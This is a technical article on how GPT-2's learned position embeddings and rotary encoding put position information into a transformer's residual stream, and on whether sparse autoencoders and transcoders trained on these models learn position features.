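# Position features in sparse dictionaries under learned and rotary position encodings

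## How position enters GPT-2 and rotary models, and what sparse dictionaries learn

Position encoding gives a language model the order of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 adds a trained vector to each token for its position in the sequence. Most current models use rotary encoding, which adds no vector to the token and instead rotates its query and key vectors inside the attention computation by an angle that grows with position.

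To study what these models compute, researchers train sparse dictionaries, which break a model's internal vectors into a small number of recognisable parts, or features. Some features in GPT-2 dictionaries respond to a token's position and hardly at all to which token it is. It is less clear whether dictionaries trained on rotary models should contain similar features. The answer matters for explaining why a model attended to one earlier word and not another.

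### The residual stream and attention

GPT-2 and the rotary models are transformers, which keep one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself and is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

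Write $x_m$ for the stream at position $m$ as it enters a layer. The layer's attention heads add their outputs first. Then the MLP, a small feed-forward network that handles each token separately, adds its own:

$$x_m^{\text{mid}} = x_m + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x_0,\dots,x_m), \qquad x_m^{\text{next}} = x_m^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_m^{\text{mid}})$$

(Each sublayer also rescales what it reads, a step these equations leave out.) Only attention moves information from one token to another.

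A head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_m = W_Q x_m, \qquad k_n = W_K x_n, \qquad v_n = W_V x_n$$

The query belongs to the attending token at position $m$, and the key and value belong to the attended token at position $n$. The attention score $s_{mn}$ is the dot product of $q_m$ and $k_n$, divided by the square root of the head's width $d$, which is 64 in the smallest GPT-2. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head writes a weighted sum of values:

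$$A_{mn} = \frac{\exp(s_{mn})}{\sum_{j \le m} \exp(s_{mj})}, \qquad \text{head}(m) = W_O \sum_{n \le m} A_{mn} v_n$$

Both sums stop at $m$ because the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model uses this mask because its task is to predict what comes next.

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two separable circuits. The QK circuit ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit ($W_V$ and $W_O$) determines what information it moves from the attended positions. Position can affect either circuit.

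The attention score described so far does not depend on word order. If we swap "dog" and "man" in "The dog bit the man.", a first-layer head at the closing full stop has the same keys and values, gives them the same weights, and writes the same output. To let the model tell the two sentences apart, GPT-2 includes position information in the input.

### Learned position embeddings

GPT-2 holds a table of 1,024 trained vectors, one for each position it can handle. In GPT-2 small each vector has 768 numbers, the same width as the residual stream. If $t_m$ is the embedding of the token at position $m$ and $p_m$ the vector for the position, the first layer receives

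$$x_m = t_m + p_m, \qquad m = 0, \dots, 1023$$

The model learns the vectors $p_m$ during training, and nothing forces neighbouring positions to have similar vectors or makes the vectors encode distance. Elhage and colleagues compare them to token addresses. Every later head and MLP can read a position vector from the residual stream unless some layer removes it by writing its negative. Position vectors also contribute to the attention scores. Expanding a first-layer score gives several terms, including $p_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, p_n$, which depends on the two positions but not on the words.

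### Rotary encoding

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed putting position into the comparison between query and key. The idea is easiest to see in a head with only two dimensions, where queries and keys are arrows in a plane. Let $R(\varphi)$ be the matrix that turns an arrow through the angle $\varphi$. Rotary encoding turns the query at position $m$ by $m\theta$ and the key at position $n$ by $n\theta$, for some fixed angle $\theta$, and only then takes the dot product:

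$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)^\top \big(R(n\theta)\,k\big) = q^\top R(m\theta)^\top R(n\theta)\,k = q^\top R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k$$

The last step works because transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and the angles of successive rotations add. Rotating back by $m\theta$ and forward by $n\theta$ is the same as rotating once by $(n-m)\theta$, so the result depends on $m$ and $n$ only through their difference.

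Suppose $\theta$ is one radian and the query and key are the same unit vector before rotation. Their dot product after rotation is then the cosine of the offset. For a query at position 7 and a key at position 5, it is cos 2, about −0.42, and it is the same for positions 907 and 905. For positions 7 and 6, it is cos 1, about 0.54.

Real heads have more dimensions, and the model splits them into pairs that turn at different speeds. In the standard setup, which Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, write out in full, pair number $\ell$ of a head of width $d$ turns by $\theta_\ell = 10000^{-2\ell/d}$ per token. With a width of 128, the fastest pair comes full circle about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Stacking the small rotations along the diagonal of one large matrix gives the score for the whole head:

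$$s_{mn} = \frac{q_m^\top\, R_{n-m}\, k_n}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The rotation does not change the lengths of the vectors, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes. It also does not change the value vectors. The model uses the rotated queries and keys only to compute attention scores, so they are never added to the residual stream.

For a given query and key, the formula makes the score depend on position only through the offset. But the head computes $q_m$ and $k_n$ from the residual stream, so if the stream at position $m$ carries some trace of $m$, that trace passes into the query and then into the score. The formula doesn't account for this because it describes only the rotation's contribution.

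Rotary encoding is now the default. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls it the most common strategy for standard multi-head attention and for the grouped-query variant, in which several heads share keys and values. Many models depart from it, though. Raschka's running catalogue of model designs, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists several models from autumn 2026, including a Meta model with 816 billion parameters, that apply rotary encoding only in layers with a short attention window. Their layers that attend to the full context have no position encoding. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model, also omits it from its sparse-attention layers, and Inkling 2 Mini adds a learned bias to the attention score that depends on relative position. No entry from September to November 2026 lists a learned absolute vector like GPT-2's. Raschka attributes the shift away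 from such vectors to rotary encoding's natural fit with attention and its better behaviour in long contexts.

Learned position encodings still matter here because interpretability researchers still often study GPT-2 small, which uses them. Results about its position vectors don't automatically apply to current models.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A residual stream has a few hundred to several thousand dimensions, and models appear to represent many more concepts than that. The leading hypothesis, superposition, is that models store concepts as overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse dictionary is an attempt to recover those directions.

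The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by reconstruction. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a long list of feature activations $f$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from the few that remain:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, give each feature its own learned threshold and train with the loss

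$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the second term counts the active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser and less accurate dictionary.

An SAE can read any activation, and the choice decides what it could possibly learn about position. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, an informal research note on GPT-2 small, studies an SAE that reads the sum $t_m + p_m$ before the first layer has touched it. That SAE has 24,576 features for 768 dimensions. The Gemma Scope SAEs read one of three places in each layer:

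- the outputs of all the attention heads, joined end to end, before the matrix $W_O$
- the output of the MLP, after a normalisation step
- the residual stream after the MLP has written to it

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the successor collection, Gemma Scope 2, which provides SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

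None of these dictionaries receives a token's index as input. Lieberum and colleagues also shuffle the activations in buckets of about a million before training, so each vector is separated from its neighbours in the text. A position feature can therefore form only if vectors from different positions differ systematically. Lieberum and colleagues also exclude the BOS token, the fixed beginning-of-sequence token that many models place at position 0, so their SAEs could not learn anything specific to its activations.

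A transcoder has almost the same equations and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and train it to minimise

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

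Here $x$ is normally the stream after the layer's attention heads have written to it, $x_m^{\text{mid}}$ in the notation above. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly the feature responds to $x$, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. One of the features they found in GPT-2 small's first MLP gets its strongest direct input from tokens such as "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and seems to respond to Polish and similar surnames. This is a content feature, whereas a position feature would respond in a similarly selective way to places in the text.

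An SAE's loss includes every part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so a large position signal in the residual stream should produce features whether or not the model uses it. A transcoder's loss includes only errors in the MLP's output, so a transcoder learns position features only if position changes that output. The absence of position features in a transcoder is therefore rather weak evidence that the stream carries no position. Their absence in an SAE is better evidence, but not proof, because a faint signal can end up in the reconstruction error.

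The architecture of the Pythia models, a family of open models with rotary encoding, prevents a first-layer transcoder from learning anything about position beyond what the token's identity reveals. Dunefsky and colleagues note that these models run attention and MLP in parallel from the same input, so the transcoder receives only the token embedding.

### Three senses of position

"Position" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a feature can follow one of them while ignoring the others. Suppose a document has a full stop at position 40, counting from zero, and continues with "The old dog slept by the door", one token per word. The absolute position of "dog" is 43. Its boundary-relative position, measured from the last full stop, is 3. When a head at "slept" attends to "dog", the relative offset between them is 1. Small edits to the text change these numbers independently:

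| Text after the full stop | Absolute position of "dog" | Distance from the full stop | Offset from "slept" to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old dog slept | 43 | 3 | 1 |
| The old dog slept, with 100 more tokens earlier in the document | 143 | 3 | 1 |
| The old brown dog slept | 44 | 4 | 1 |
| The old dog then slept | 43 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-2's embeddings supply absolute position directly, and rotary encoding supplies the relative offset between tokens. Neither supplies the distance from a boundary such as a full stop or a newline, so a model has to work that out from the text. A rotary model can do this because its heads can find the full stop and are sensitive to offsets. Boundary-relative features in a rotary model's dictionary would therefore be much less surprising than absolute-position features. Relative offset differs from both of the other quantities because it is a property of a pair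 of tokens, while a feature's activation belongs to a single token.

### Frozen attention

Researchers train dictionaries partly in order to trace how features influence one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, present the result as an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the output, and the errors left over from reconstruction. The weight of an edge is the amount one node adds to another. Such sums make sense only if everything between two features is linear, and the softmax isn't. So they run the model once on the prompt, record every attention weight, and treat the weights as constants from then on. This is frozen attention. Take a source feature at position $n$ with activation $a$ and decoder direction $u$, and a target feature at position $m$ with encoder direction $e$. Leaving normalisation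 aside, the part of the edge that runs through a single head is

$$a \cdot A_{mn} \cdot \big(e^\top W_O W_V\, u\big)$$

The weight $A_{mn}$ enters this product only as a number, say 0.9, and the graph omits the computation that produced it. Consider a head that attends to the previous token, whatever that token is. In a rotary model, its preference for an offset of 1 comes from the matrix $R_{n-m}$, which enters the attention score before the softmax. An attribution graph will have a correctly weighted edge from an "Aunt" feature on one token to a "previous token was Aunt" feature on the next, but nothing in the graph will represent the offset. In GPT-2, the graph can show how a position vector affects later features through the stream and the values, but it still omits the vector's effect on where heads attend.

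Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs account for the information that flows between tokens "but not why the model moved that information", and they found many prompts on which this omission made the graphs "essentially useless". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, try to address this with QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. They add in a footnote that rotary scores also depend on positional information that is not in the residual stream. If so, features read from the stream cannot fully account for the score.

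### The claim about rotary models

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described small models that added position vectors only when computing queries and keys. They wrote that this mechanism "doesn't put positional information into the residual stream" and that rotary attention has the same property. A dictionary learns its directions from the activations it is trained on, and rotary encoding adds no positional direction to those activations, so dictionaries trained on rotary models should contain no positional directions.

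That position is not *added* to the residual stream and that it is not *present* there are separate claims that need separate support. The first describes a rotary model's architecture, and anyone can check it in the code. The first layer receives $t_m$ where GPT-2's would receive $t_m + p_m$. The second describes a trained model's activations. It means that at no layer do the vectors at different positions differ systematically, apart from differences due to the text at those positions. The first claim implies the second only before the first attention layer. After that layer, every $x_m$ includes a weighted sum over the tokens before it. The weights depend on offsets, and the causal mask lets later tokens draw on more predecessors than earlier ones.

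The claim about rotary models is already open to doubt. Peng and colleagues argue that, in practice, rotary encoding carries more than relative position. Some of the slow pairs never complete a full turn within the training context, so every token has a unique angle relative to the first token, and they presume that a network can use this to determine absolute position. Their argument concerns the information available to attention, and they did not test whether models write absolute position into the residual stream. But a dictionary responds to whatever is in the activations, regardless of its source, so the claim holds only if nothing a rotary model computes between its token embeddings and the dictionary's input adds position information.

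## What the equations say about position in the residual stream

The equations show that a rotary model adds no position vector and that its first layer's input carries no position, but that some later activations do. The case against position features in these models relies on the first two points, but also on the claim that no later activation carries position, which the equations contradict. The causal mask and the tokens at the start of the text are enough to introduce position into later activations, and the rotation has little to do with it.

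The first layer of a rotary model receives only token embeddings, so "dog" enters as the same vector at position 3 and at position 3,000. Token identity can still correlate with position. If BOS is always at position 0, its embedding marks that position, and if documents tend to open with titles, early positions will have slightly unusual average embeddings. These correlations come from the input text rather than the architecture.

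### Why offsets are not enough

A head at position $i$ has $i+1$ tokens to attend to, so one might expect position to leak into the stream at once. It doesn't always. Take a text that consists of one token repeated, with no BOS. In the first layer every position has the same value vector $v$, and a head at position $i$ computes

$$\sum_{n \le i} A_{in}\, v = v \sum_{n \le i} A_{in} = v$$

because softmax weights sum to one. The rotation can change the weights as much as it likes without changing this result. The MLP and the normalisation steps handle each position separately, so they turn equal vectors into equal vectors, and the next layer starts from the same situation.

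*Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to prove that models with relative encodings cannot approximate every function of a sequence, however deep or wide they are. For instance, given identical tokens, such a model can't output a large number at the first position and zero at the others. *StableMask* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about causal models, including those with rotary encoding. To fix this, it adds extra scores, which belong to no token, to the softmax. The real tokens then share less than the full weight at early positions and all of it at the last one, so identical tokens produce outputs of different sizes.

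With an ordinary softmax, position can enter the residual stream only if the tokens differ. They do in real text, and a BOS token provides the most convenient difference.

### Counting from a fixed first token

Position 0 can attend only to itself, while a head at position $i$ divides its attention among $i+1$ tokens. Suppose that all its scores are equal, so that each token gets a weight of $1/(i+1)$. Suppose also that $W_V$ picks out something only BOS has and returns zero for every other token. If $u$ is the vector the head writes when it attends to BOS alone, then

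$$\text{head}(i) = \frac{1}{i+1}\, u$$

The component along $u$ has size 0.5 at position 1, 0.1 at position 9 and 0.01 at position 99, whatever the words are. So one attention layer has put a signal for absolute position in the residual stream.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad et al., 2023) gives explicit weights that let a causal transformer compute a token's position $i$ without a position encoding. The construction reserves three coordinates of the embedding: the first is 1 for every token, the second is 1 only for BOS, and the third starts at 0. The keys depend only on the first coordinate, so they are identical and the head attends equally to every token up to position $i$. The values use the second coordinate, and the head writes $1/(i+1)$ into the third. A wide enough MLP can then compute $i$ from that value.

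Their proof concerns models with no position encoding. In a rotary model, identical keys would not give equal scores, because the rotation turns each key by a different angle. But the proof holds for any $W_Q$, and setting $W_Q$ to zero makes the score zero at every offset, so the construction also works in a rotary model. A less artificial head can have nearly constant scores over 2,000 tokens if its queries and keys use only the slowest rotary pair, which turns by only about 13 degrees over that distance in a head of width 128.

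The resulting code is very uneven. Neighbouring positions differ by $1/\big((i+1)(i+2)\big)$, which is large at the start of the text and tiny later on:

| Position | Size along $u$, equal scores | Drop to the next position | Size along $u$, BOS weighted 100 to 1 | Drop to the next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.990 | 0.0097 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.917 | 0.0083 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.503 | 0.0025 |
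| 999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.091 | 0.00008 |

With equal scores, positions 9 and 10 are about as far apart as positions 99 and 999. A later layer that can barely separate 9 from 10 could not separate 99 from 500.

The right-hand columns show that a head can change which positions it distinguishes best by changing how much weight it gives BOS. If BOS gets $c$ times the weight of any other token, its share is $c/(c+i)$. With $c = 100$, the code is much coarser at position 1 than with $c = 1$, but about 25 times finer at position 99. At position $i$, the drop to the next position is largest when $c$ is about $i$, where it is about $1/(4i)$. Several heads with different values of $c$ could therefore cover a long context better than one head could, though resolution would still fall with distance from the start.

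Heads that concentrate on nearby tokens do worse. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, consider a head whose score is some function $f$ of the offset alone, which makes the softmax denominator at position $i$

$$Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} \exp f(d)$$

If each step back halves the weight, this sum goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, and by position 9 it is within 0.1% of that limit. Such a head can distinguish the first few positions but hardly any later ones.

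None of this replaces GPT-2's position table. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) describes the $1/(i+1)$ signal as weaker than the ways models with absolute encodings can use position. GPT-2's vectors for positions 900 and 901 can point in quite different directions, whereas in the construction above all positions share one direction and differ only in magnitude.

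### When the first token varies

Some models do not start their input with BOS. Suppose the text can begin with any token, the values at all positions come from the same distribution, and the head again weights them equally. The head's output at position $i$ is then the average of $i+1$ values. Averaging more values does not change the expected average, so the position mean of this output is the same everywhere, as *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows.

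If the values are independent and each has variance $s^2$, the average of $i+1$ of them has variance $s^2/(i+1)$, so the spread shrinks as position $i$ increases. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) derived this in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* for an untrained model with no position encoding, random weights and random inputs. They also checked that later steps don't erase the dependence on position. The residual connection adds the token's own embedding, whose variance is the same at all positions. Layer normalisation divides out the overall size of the vector, but the variance of individual coordinates still depends on position. A small classifier with one ReLU step, trained on the outputs of the frozen random network, could predict positions from them, and did so better when the network had more layers.

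The ReLU turns a difference in spread into a difference in average. If one coordinate $z$ of the head's output is normally distributed around zero, the average of $\max(0, z)$ is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of $z$. With $s = 1$, this average is 0.40 at position 0, 0.20 at position 3 and 0.04 at position 99. An MLP neuron that computes $\max(0, z)$ adds its output direction to the stream, scaled by that value, so the stream has a direction whose average strength falls with position.

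A single neuron gives a poor estimate of position because it is inactive half the time. Pooling 100 independent coordinates would give the standard deviation to within about 8%, and therefore the position to within about 15%. That is an error of one or two tokens at position 9 and about 15 tokens at position 99.

Like the code based on BOS, this one becomes less accurate further into the sequence. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) reported that pattern in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, before anyone had derived it. They trained models with no position encoding and found that a classifier could recover positions from the hidden layers, but less accurately later in the sequence. They conjectured that causal attention lets a model count a token's predecessors. Both codes predict the loss of accuracy, so it doesn't show which of them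 the models used.

Training may also weaken the variance signal. Chi and colleagues found it largely intact in the lowest layer of a trained model but less intact in higher layers. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained small models on tasks such as addition and reversing digits. In these models, vector lengths, a proxy for variance, no longer fell steadily with position, and in one example the last layer reversed the order.

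Another proposed signal is the similarity of neighbouring vectors, which arises because two nearby averages share most of their terms. If the values are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the averages at positions $i$ and $j$, where $i < j$, is $\sqrt{(i+1)/(j+1)}$. This is 0.95 for positions 9 and 10, and 0.32 for positions 9 and 99. An attention head could use this similarity because it compares tokens. A sparse dictionary encodes each vector separately, so similarity between neighbours cannot produce a position feature unless the model first converts it into a direction that is the same across texts.

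All of this assumed equal attention weights. If some tokens get more attention than others whatever the query is, the position mean itself changes, even without an MLP. Dong and colleagues give an example in which keys and values are both computed from the same coordinate, which is normally distributed around zero. At position 0 the only token gets all the weight, so the average output is zero. From position 1 onwards, tokens with larger values get more of the weight, so the average rises. In their simulation of 10,000 random sequences, it rose quickly over the first positions and then levelled off, both with rotary encoding and without any encoding.

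The first token can also become distinctive without being the same token in every sequence. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, report that heads in the first layer of Llama 2, a rotary model, tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so its output differs from all the others, whether or not it is BOS. From the second layer on, this difference could serve the same role as the BOS embedding in the construction above. It is unclear how general this is, because they found this first-layer behaviour only in Llama 2 among the models they studied.

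The mark also fails in long runs of one repeated word, as we would expect from the argument about identical tokens. As the run grows, the share of attention that goes to anything before it shrinks towards zero. Yona and colleagues prove that the last repeat then becomes indistinguishable from a text containing only that word, so the model treats it as a first token.

### Sliding windows

Several recent models restrict attention in some layers to the most recent $W$ tokens. In these layers, the softmax sums over $i+1$ tokens until the window is full, and over $W$ tokens after that. With a window of 512 and equal scores, a first-layer head gives BOS a weight of $1/(i+1)$ up to position 511 and zero at later positions, so it cannot distinguish position 600 from position 6,000.

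Each additional layer lets information from BOS travel about one window further. In the second layer, for example, position 600 can attend to position 500, which already carries information from BOS. Dong and colleagues observed this in a model with 512-token windows and no position encoding, where the number of distinct position means grew by about 512 per layer. Beyond the reach of the whole stack, position has no effect, so two tokens with the same preceding text within that reach get identical activations.

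One layer with full attention is enough to remove the limit. In the recent models whose full-context layers have no position encoding, the proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues applies to those layers without setting $W_Q$ to zero, provided the layer's input still distinguishes BOS from other tokens.

### Sequential and parallel blocks

Whether a first-layer transcoder could learn any of this depends on how the layer is wired. In the sequential design, the attention heads write to the stream before the MLP reads it, so a transcoder on the first MLP already sees whatever position signal the first attention layer has produced. In the parallel design, which Dunefsky and colleagues point out in the Pythia models, attention and the MLP both read the stream as it enters the layer, and the model adds their outputs together afterwards:

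$$x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{head}_h(i) + \text{MLP}(x_i)$$

A transcoder on Pythia's first MLP would therefore miss even a perfect position code written by the attention heads in the same layer, so its failure to find position features is not evidence about rotary encoding. The second layer's transcoder is the first that could find them. The variance signal also reaches the MLPs a layer later, because no MLP reads the averaged values before the second layer. An SAE on the residual stream after the first layer receives the attention output in both designs.

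### Whether a model or a dictionary would use the signal

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and they say the mechanism a trained model learns is unclear. Their models without position encoding had attention patterns most like those of models that add a learned bias for each relative offset, and less like those of models with absolute encodings. Rotary encoding already supplies relative offsets, so training may be even less likely to make a rotary model compute absolute position. Ruscio and colleagues do find traces of absolute position in the attention scores of trained rotary models, but these could be too faint, or too spread out across directions, to show up as a feature.

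The dictionary's training loss sets a further hurdle. In the SAE loss that Lieberum and colleagues use, each active feature costs $\lambda$. Suppose the BOS signal has size $c/(i+1)$ along a direction that no other feature covers. Reconstructing it reduces the squared error by at most $c^2/(i+1)^2$, so a feature for it pays only where

$$i + 1 < \frac{c}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

If $c$ is 20 times $\sqrt{\lambda}$, the feature reduces reconstruction error by more than the sparsity penalty it adds, up to position 18. The dictionary would then contain one feature that is strong on the opening tokens and fades out, rather than separate features for positions 10, 11 and 12. Separate features could appear only if the model's MLPs first turned different magnitudes along one direction into different directions. The equations allow this but don't require it, and they don't determine $c$.

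## Position features in dictionaries trained on GPT-2

GPT-2's position table provides a much stronger signal than anything a rotary model can derive from BOS. Dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small contain position features both at the input to the first layer and three quarters of the way through the model. Finding them at the later point is more informative, because the model has just added the position vectors at the input and a dictionary could hardly miss them there.

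### The helix in the position table

GPT-2 small has 1,024 position vectors, each with 768 dimensions, but three directions account for about 90% of their variance. Yedidia (2023) found these directions in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In those three dimensions, the vectors trace a helix with roughly two turns between the first position and the last. Yedidia found a clear helix in eight of nine GPT-2 models and only a hint of one in GPT-2 XL, and had no explanation for the exception.

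The fit is worst near the ends, and positions 0 and 1,023 are outliers. In OpenAI's versions of the model, the first hundred or so position vectors also seem to rely partly on other dimensions, and they lie further apart than the rest. Gibson (2025) shows that the lengths of the later vectors vary only moderately. The token embeddings lie mostly outside the three helix dimensions, so a component that reads the sum of the token and position embeddings can recover the position with little interference from the token.

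The helix suggests why a position feature would be active over a limited range. Write the vector for position $m$ in these three dimensions as

$$p_m \approx (r\cos\omega m,\;\; r\sin\omega m,\;\; hm)$$

where $r$ is the radius, $h$ is the climb per token, and $\omega$ is the angle per token, about $2\pi/512$. Suppose a feature's encoder direction points at position $m_0$ on the circle. Its dot product with $p_m$ is a wave that peaks at $m_0$. The feature's bias subtracts a constant $b$, and the activation function sets negative values to zero:

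$$f(m) = \max\big(0,\; r\cos(\omega(m-m_0)) - b\big)$$

If $b$ is 97% of $r$, the feature is active within about 20 positions of $m_0$. It is then inactive until the helix completes a full turn, 512 tokens later.

### About 50 features for 128 positions

In 2024 two researchers spent a few days studying a 24,576-feature SAE for GPT-2 small's layer-0 input, $t_m + p_m$, trained on contexts of 128 tokens. This SAE is unusually easy to analyze because it has only about 6.4 million possible inputs, one for each of about 50,000 tokens at each of 128 positions. The researchers could compute every feature's activation on all of them without sampling text.

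To find position features, they gave each feature $i$ a position score. They averaged its activation over all tokens $t$ at each position $m$, and took the highest of these averages:

$$\text{score}_i = \max_m\; \operatorname*{mean}_t\; f_i(t, m)$$

Suppose a feature has activation 10 on "dog" and zero on every other token. Its average at each position is 10 divided by 50,000, or 0.0002. A feature with activation 1 on every token at position 60 scores 1. A high score isn't enough to identify a position feature, because a feature active on all tokens at all positions would also score highly. So the researchers also plotted the activations against position and checked how much they varied between tokens.

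The scores fell off quickly, and only about 50 features, 0.2% of the dictionary, seemed to be positional. Each was active in a single bump over one stretch of the context, and its activation varied little from token to token. Before the activation function, the curves were close to sine waves, as the helix would suggest. The match can only be rough, because most of the 128 positions fall in the irregular opening part of the table. Together the bumps covered all 128 positions. The first few positions each had a dedicated feature, sometimes several, and these were the most strongly active. Features for later positions each covered a range.

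Almost every feature in this dictionary responded to either position or content, but not both. The researchers did not expect this to hold in later layers, where attention mixes the two.

These features were almost certain to appear, because every input the SAE reconstructed included a position vector. The position vectors also lie in a small region of their own, which makes them easy to separate from the tokens. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* finds that features for single vocabulary items are also concentrated in layer 0, across five models. A layer-0 dictionary is largely a compressed copy of the model's two lookup tables, one for tokens and one for positions. Finding the position table in it confirms that the SAE works, but is little evidence of what GPT-2 does with position.

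The architecture did not determine how many position features there would be. Neighbouring position vectors are very similar, so an encoder direction that gives a high value at position 60 gives almost the same value at 61. Two features for these positions would usually be active together, and the SAE would incur the sparsity penalty twice for little gain in accuracy. One feature can represent a range of nearby positions with little error. On an ideal helix with a 512-token turn, the single direction that points at position 60 can reconstruct the circular part of the vectors for positions 50 to 70 with a squared error of at most 1.5% of their squared length. The early vectors are further apart, so sharing a feature adds more error there, which is consistent with the dedicated features the researchers found.

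This SAE also has only about half as many features as the vocabulary has tokens, and any feature it uses to refine position is unavailable for words. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model this trade-off in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. When they trained small SAEs on points from a circle, extra features kept reducing the loss slightly by dividing the circle into finer arcs, until there were dozens of them. They worry that a large SAE could use most of its features on common curves and miss rarer concepts. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct ones.

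Position looks like a strong candidate for such treatment because it is present on every token. But the possible waste in this SAE is small. The 128 positions have only 128 vectors, so there is nothing left to refine once each has its own feature. The two researchers expected the number of position features to grow predictably with the SAE's width, but they did not test this.

### Fifty features or one curve

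The main objection to reading the position features as parts of GPT-2 is that their number may depend on the dictionary's width. If it does, the count of about 50 is a property of the SAE, and GPT-2 itself represents position along a single curve. The two researchers raised this objection themselves. Each feature can be described simply and accurately, for example as "active around position 60", but a list of 50 such descriptions leaves out how the positions are arranged.

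Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curve. In what they call capture, a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the curve. All of them are active at every point, and their activations work like coordinates. In tiling, each feature covers one stretch of the curve and overlaps with its neighbours. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as years, temperatures and days of the week. The SAEs mostly produced local, overlapping features, and used more of them than the geometry required. They didn't test position, but the bumps in the GPT-2 dictionary look like tiling. Researchers have found the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for position relative to a boundary.

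The sparsity penalty in an SAE favors tiling, because a bump code can represent position with one or two active features per token, whereas coordinates for a helix would need about three.

The objection weakens the explanation of individual features but doesn't cast doubt on whether the SAE found position. An SAE that reconstructs its input well must preserve the curve somewhere, and this one preserves it in the arrangement of the decoder directions. On a helix, moving one token forward is the same rotation and the same small climb from any starting point. An attention head could use that regularity to look back a fixed distance, but a description of one bump wouldn't reveal it. Interventions on single features are also hard to interpret because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, changing one feature can push the activation off the curve, to a point that no input would produce. It therefore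 makes sense to treat the 50 features as a group, and to change them together in any experiment on what the model does with position.

### Failure beyond the training context

GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, so training an SAE on 128-token contexts leaves out seven eighths of the position table. Researchers who ran such SAEs on full-length texts found that they behaved normally up to about position 128, after which both the reconstruction error and the number of active features rose sharply. The model's predictions also got worse when the reconstructions were put back into it. At layer 0, the error was significantly larger than a random vector of similar length would have given.

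The two researchers who studied layer 0 attribute this to two kinds of error. One is simple omission: the dictionary has no features for $p_{128}$ and beyond, so it cannot rebuild those vectors. That alone would not make the result worse than a random guess. The other error is interference, in which the unfamiliar vectors activate features that have nothing to do with them. Before the activation function, a layer-0 feature with encoder direction $e$ computes

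$$e^\top t_m + e^\top p_m + b$$

Training could set $e$ and $b$ so that the position term never activated a token feature on the wrong word, but only for the 128 position vectors the SAE received. As an invented example, suppose a feature for the arrow "->" has a bias of −5, and its token term is 8 for the arrow and 1 for the fragment "leep". If the position term stays between −1 and 1, the feature is active on the arrow and never on "leep". At position 300, more than half a turn round the helix, the position term might be 4.5, which would activate the feature on "leep" with a value of 0.5. The researchers found a feature that makes exactly this mistake late in the context.

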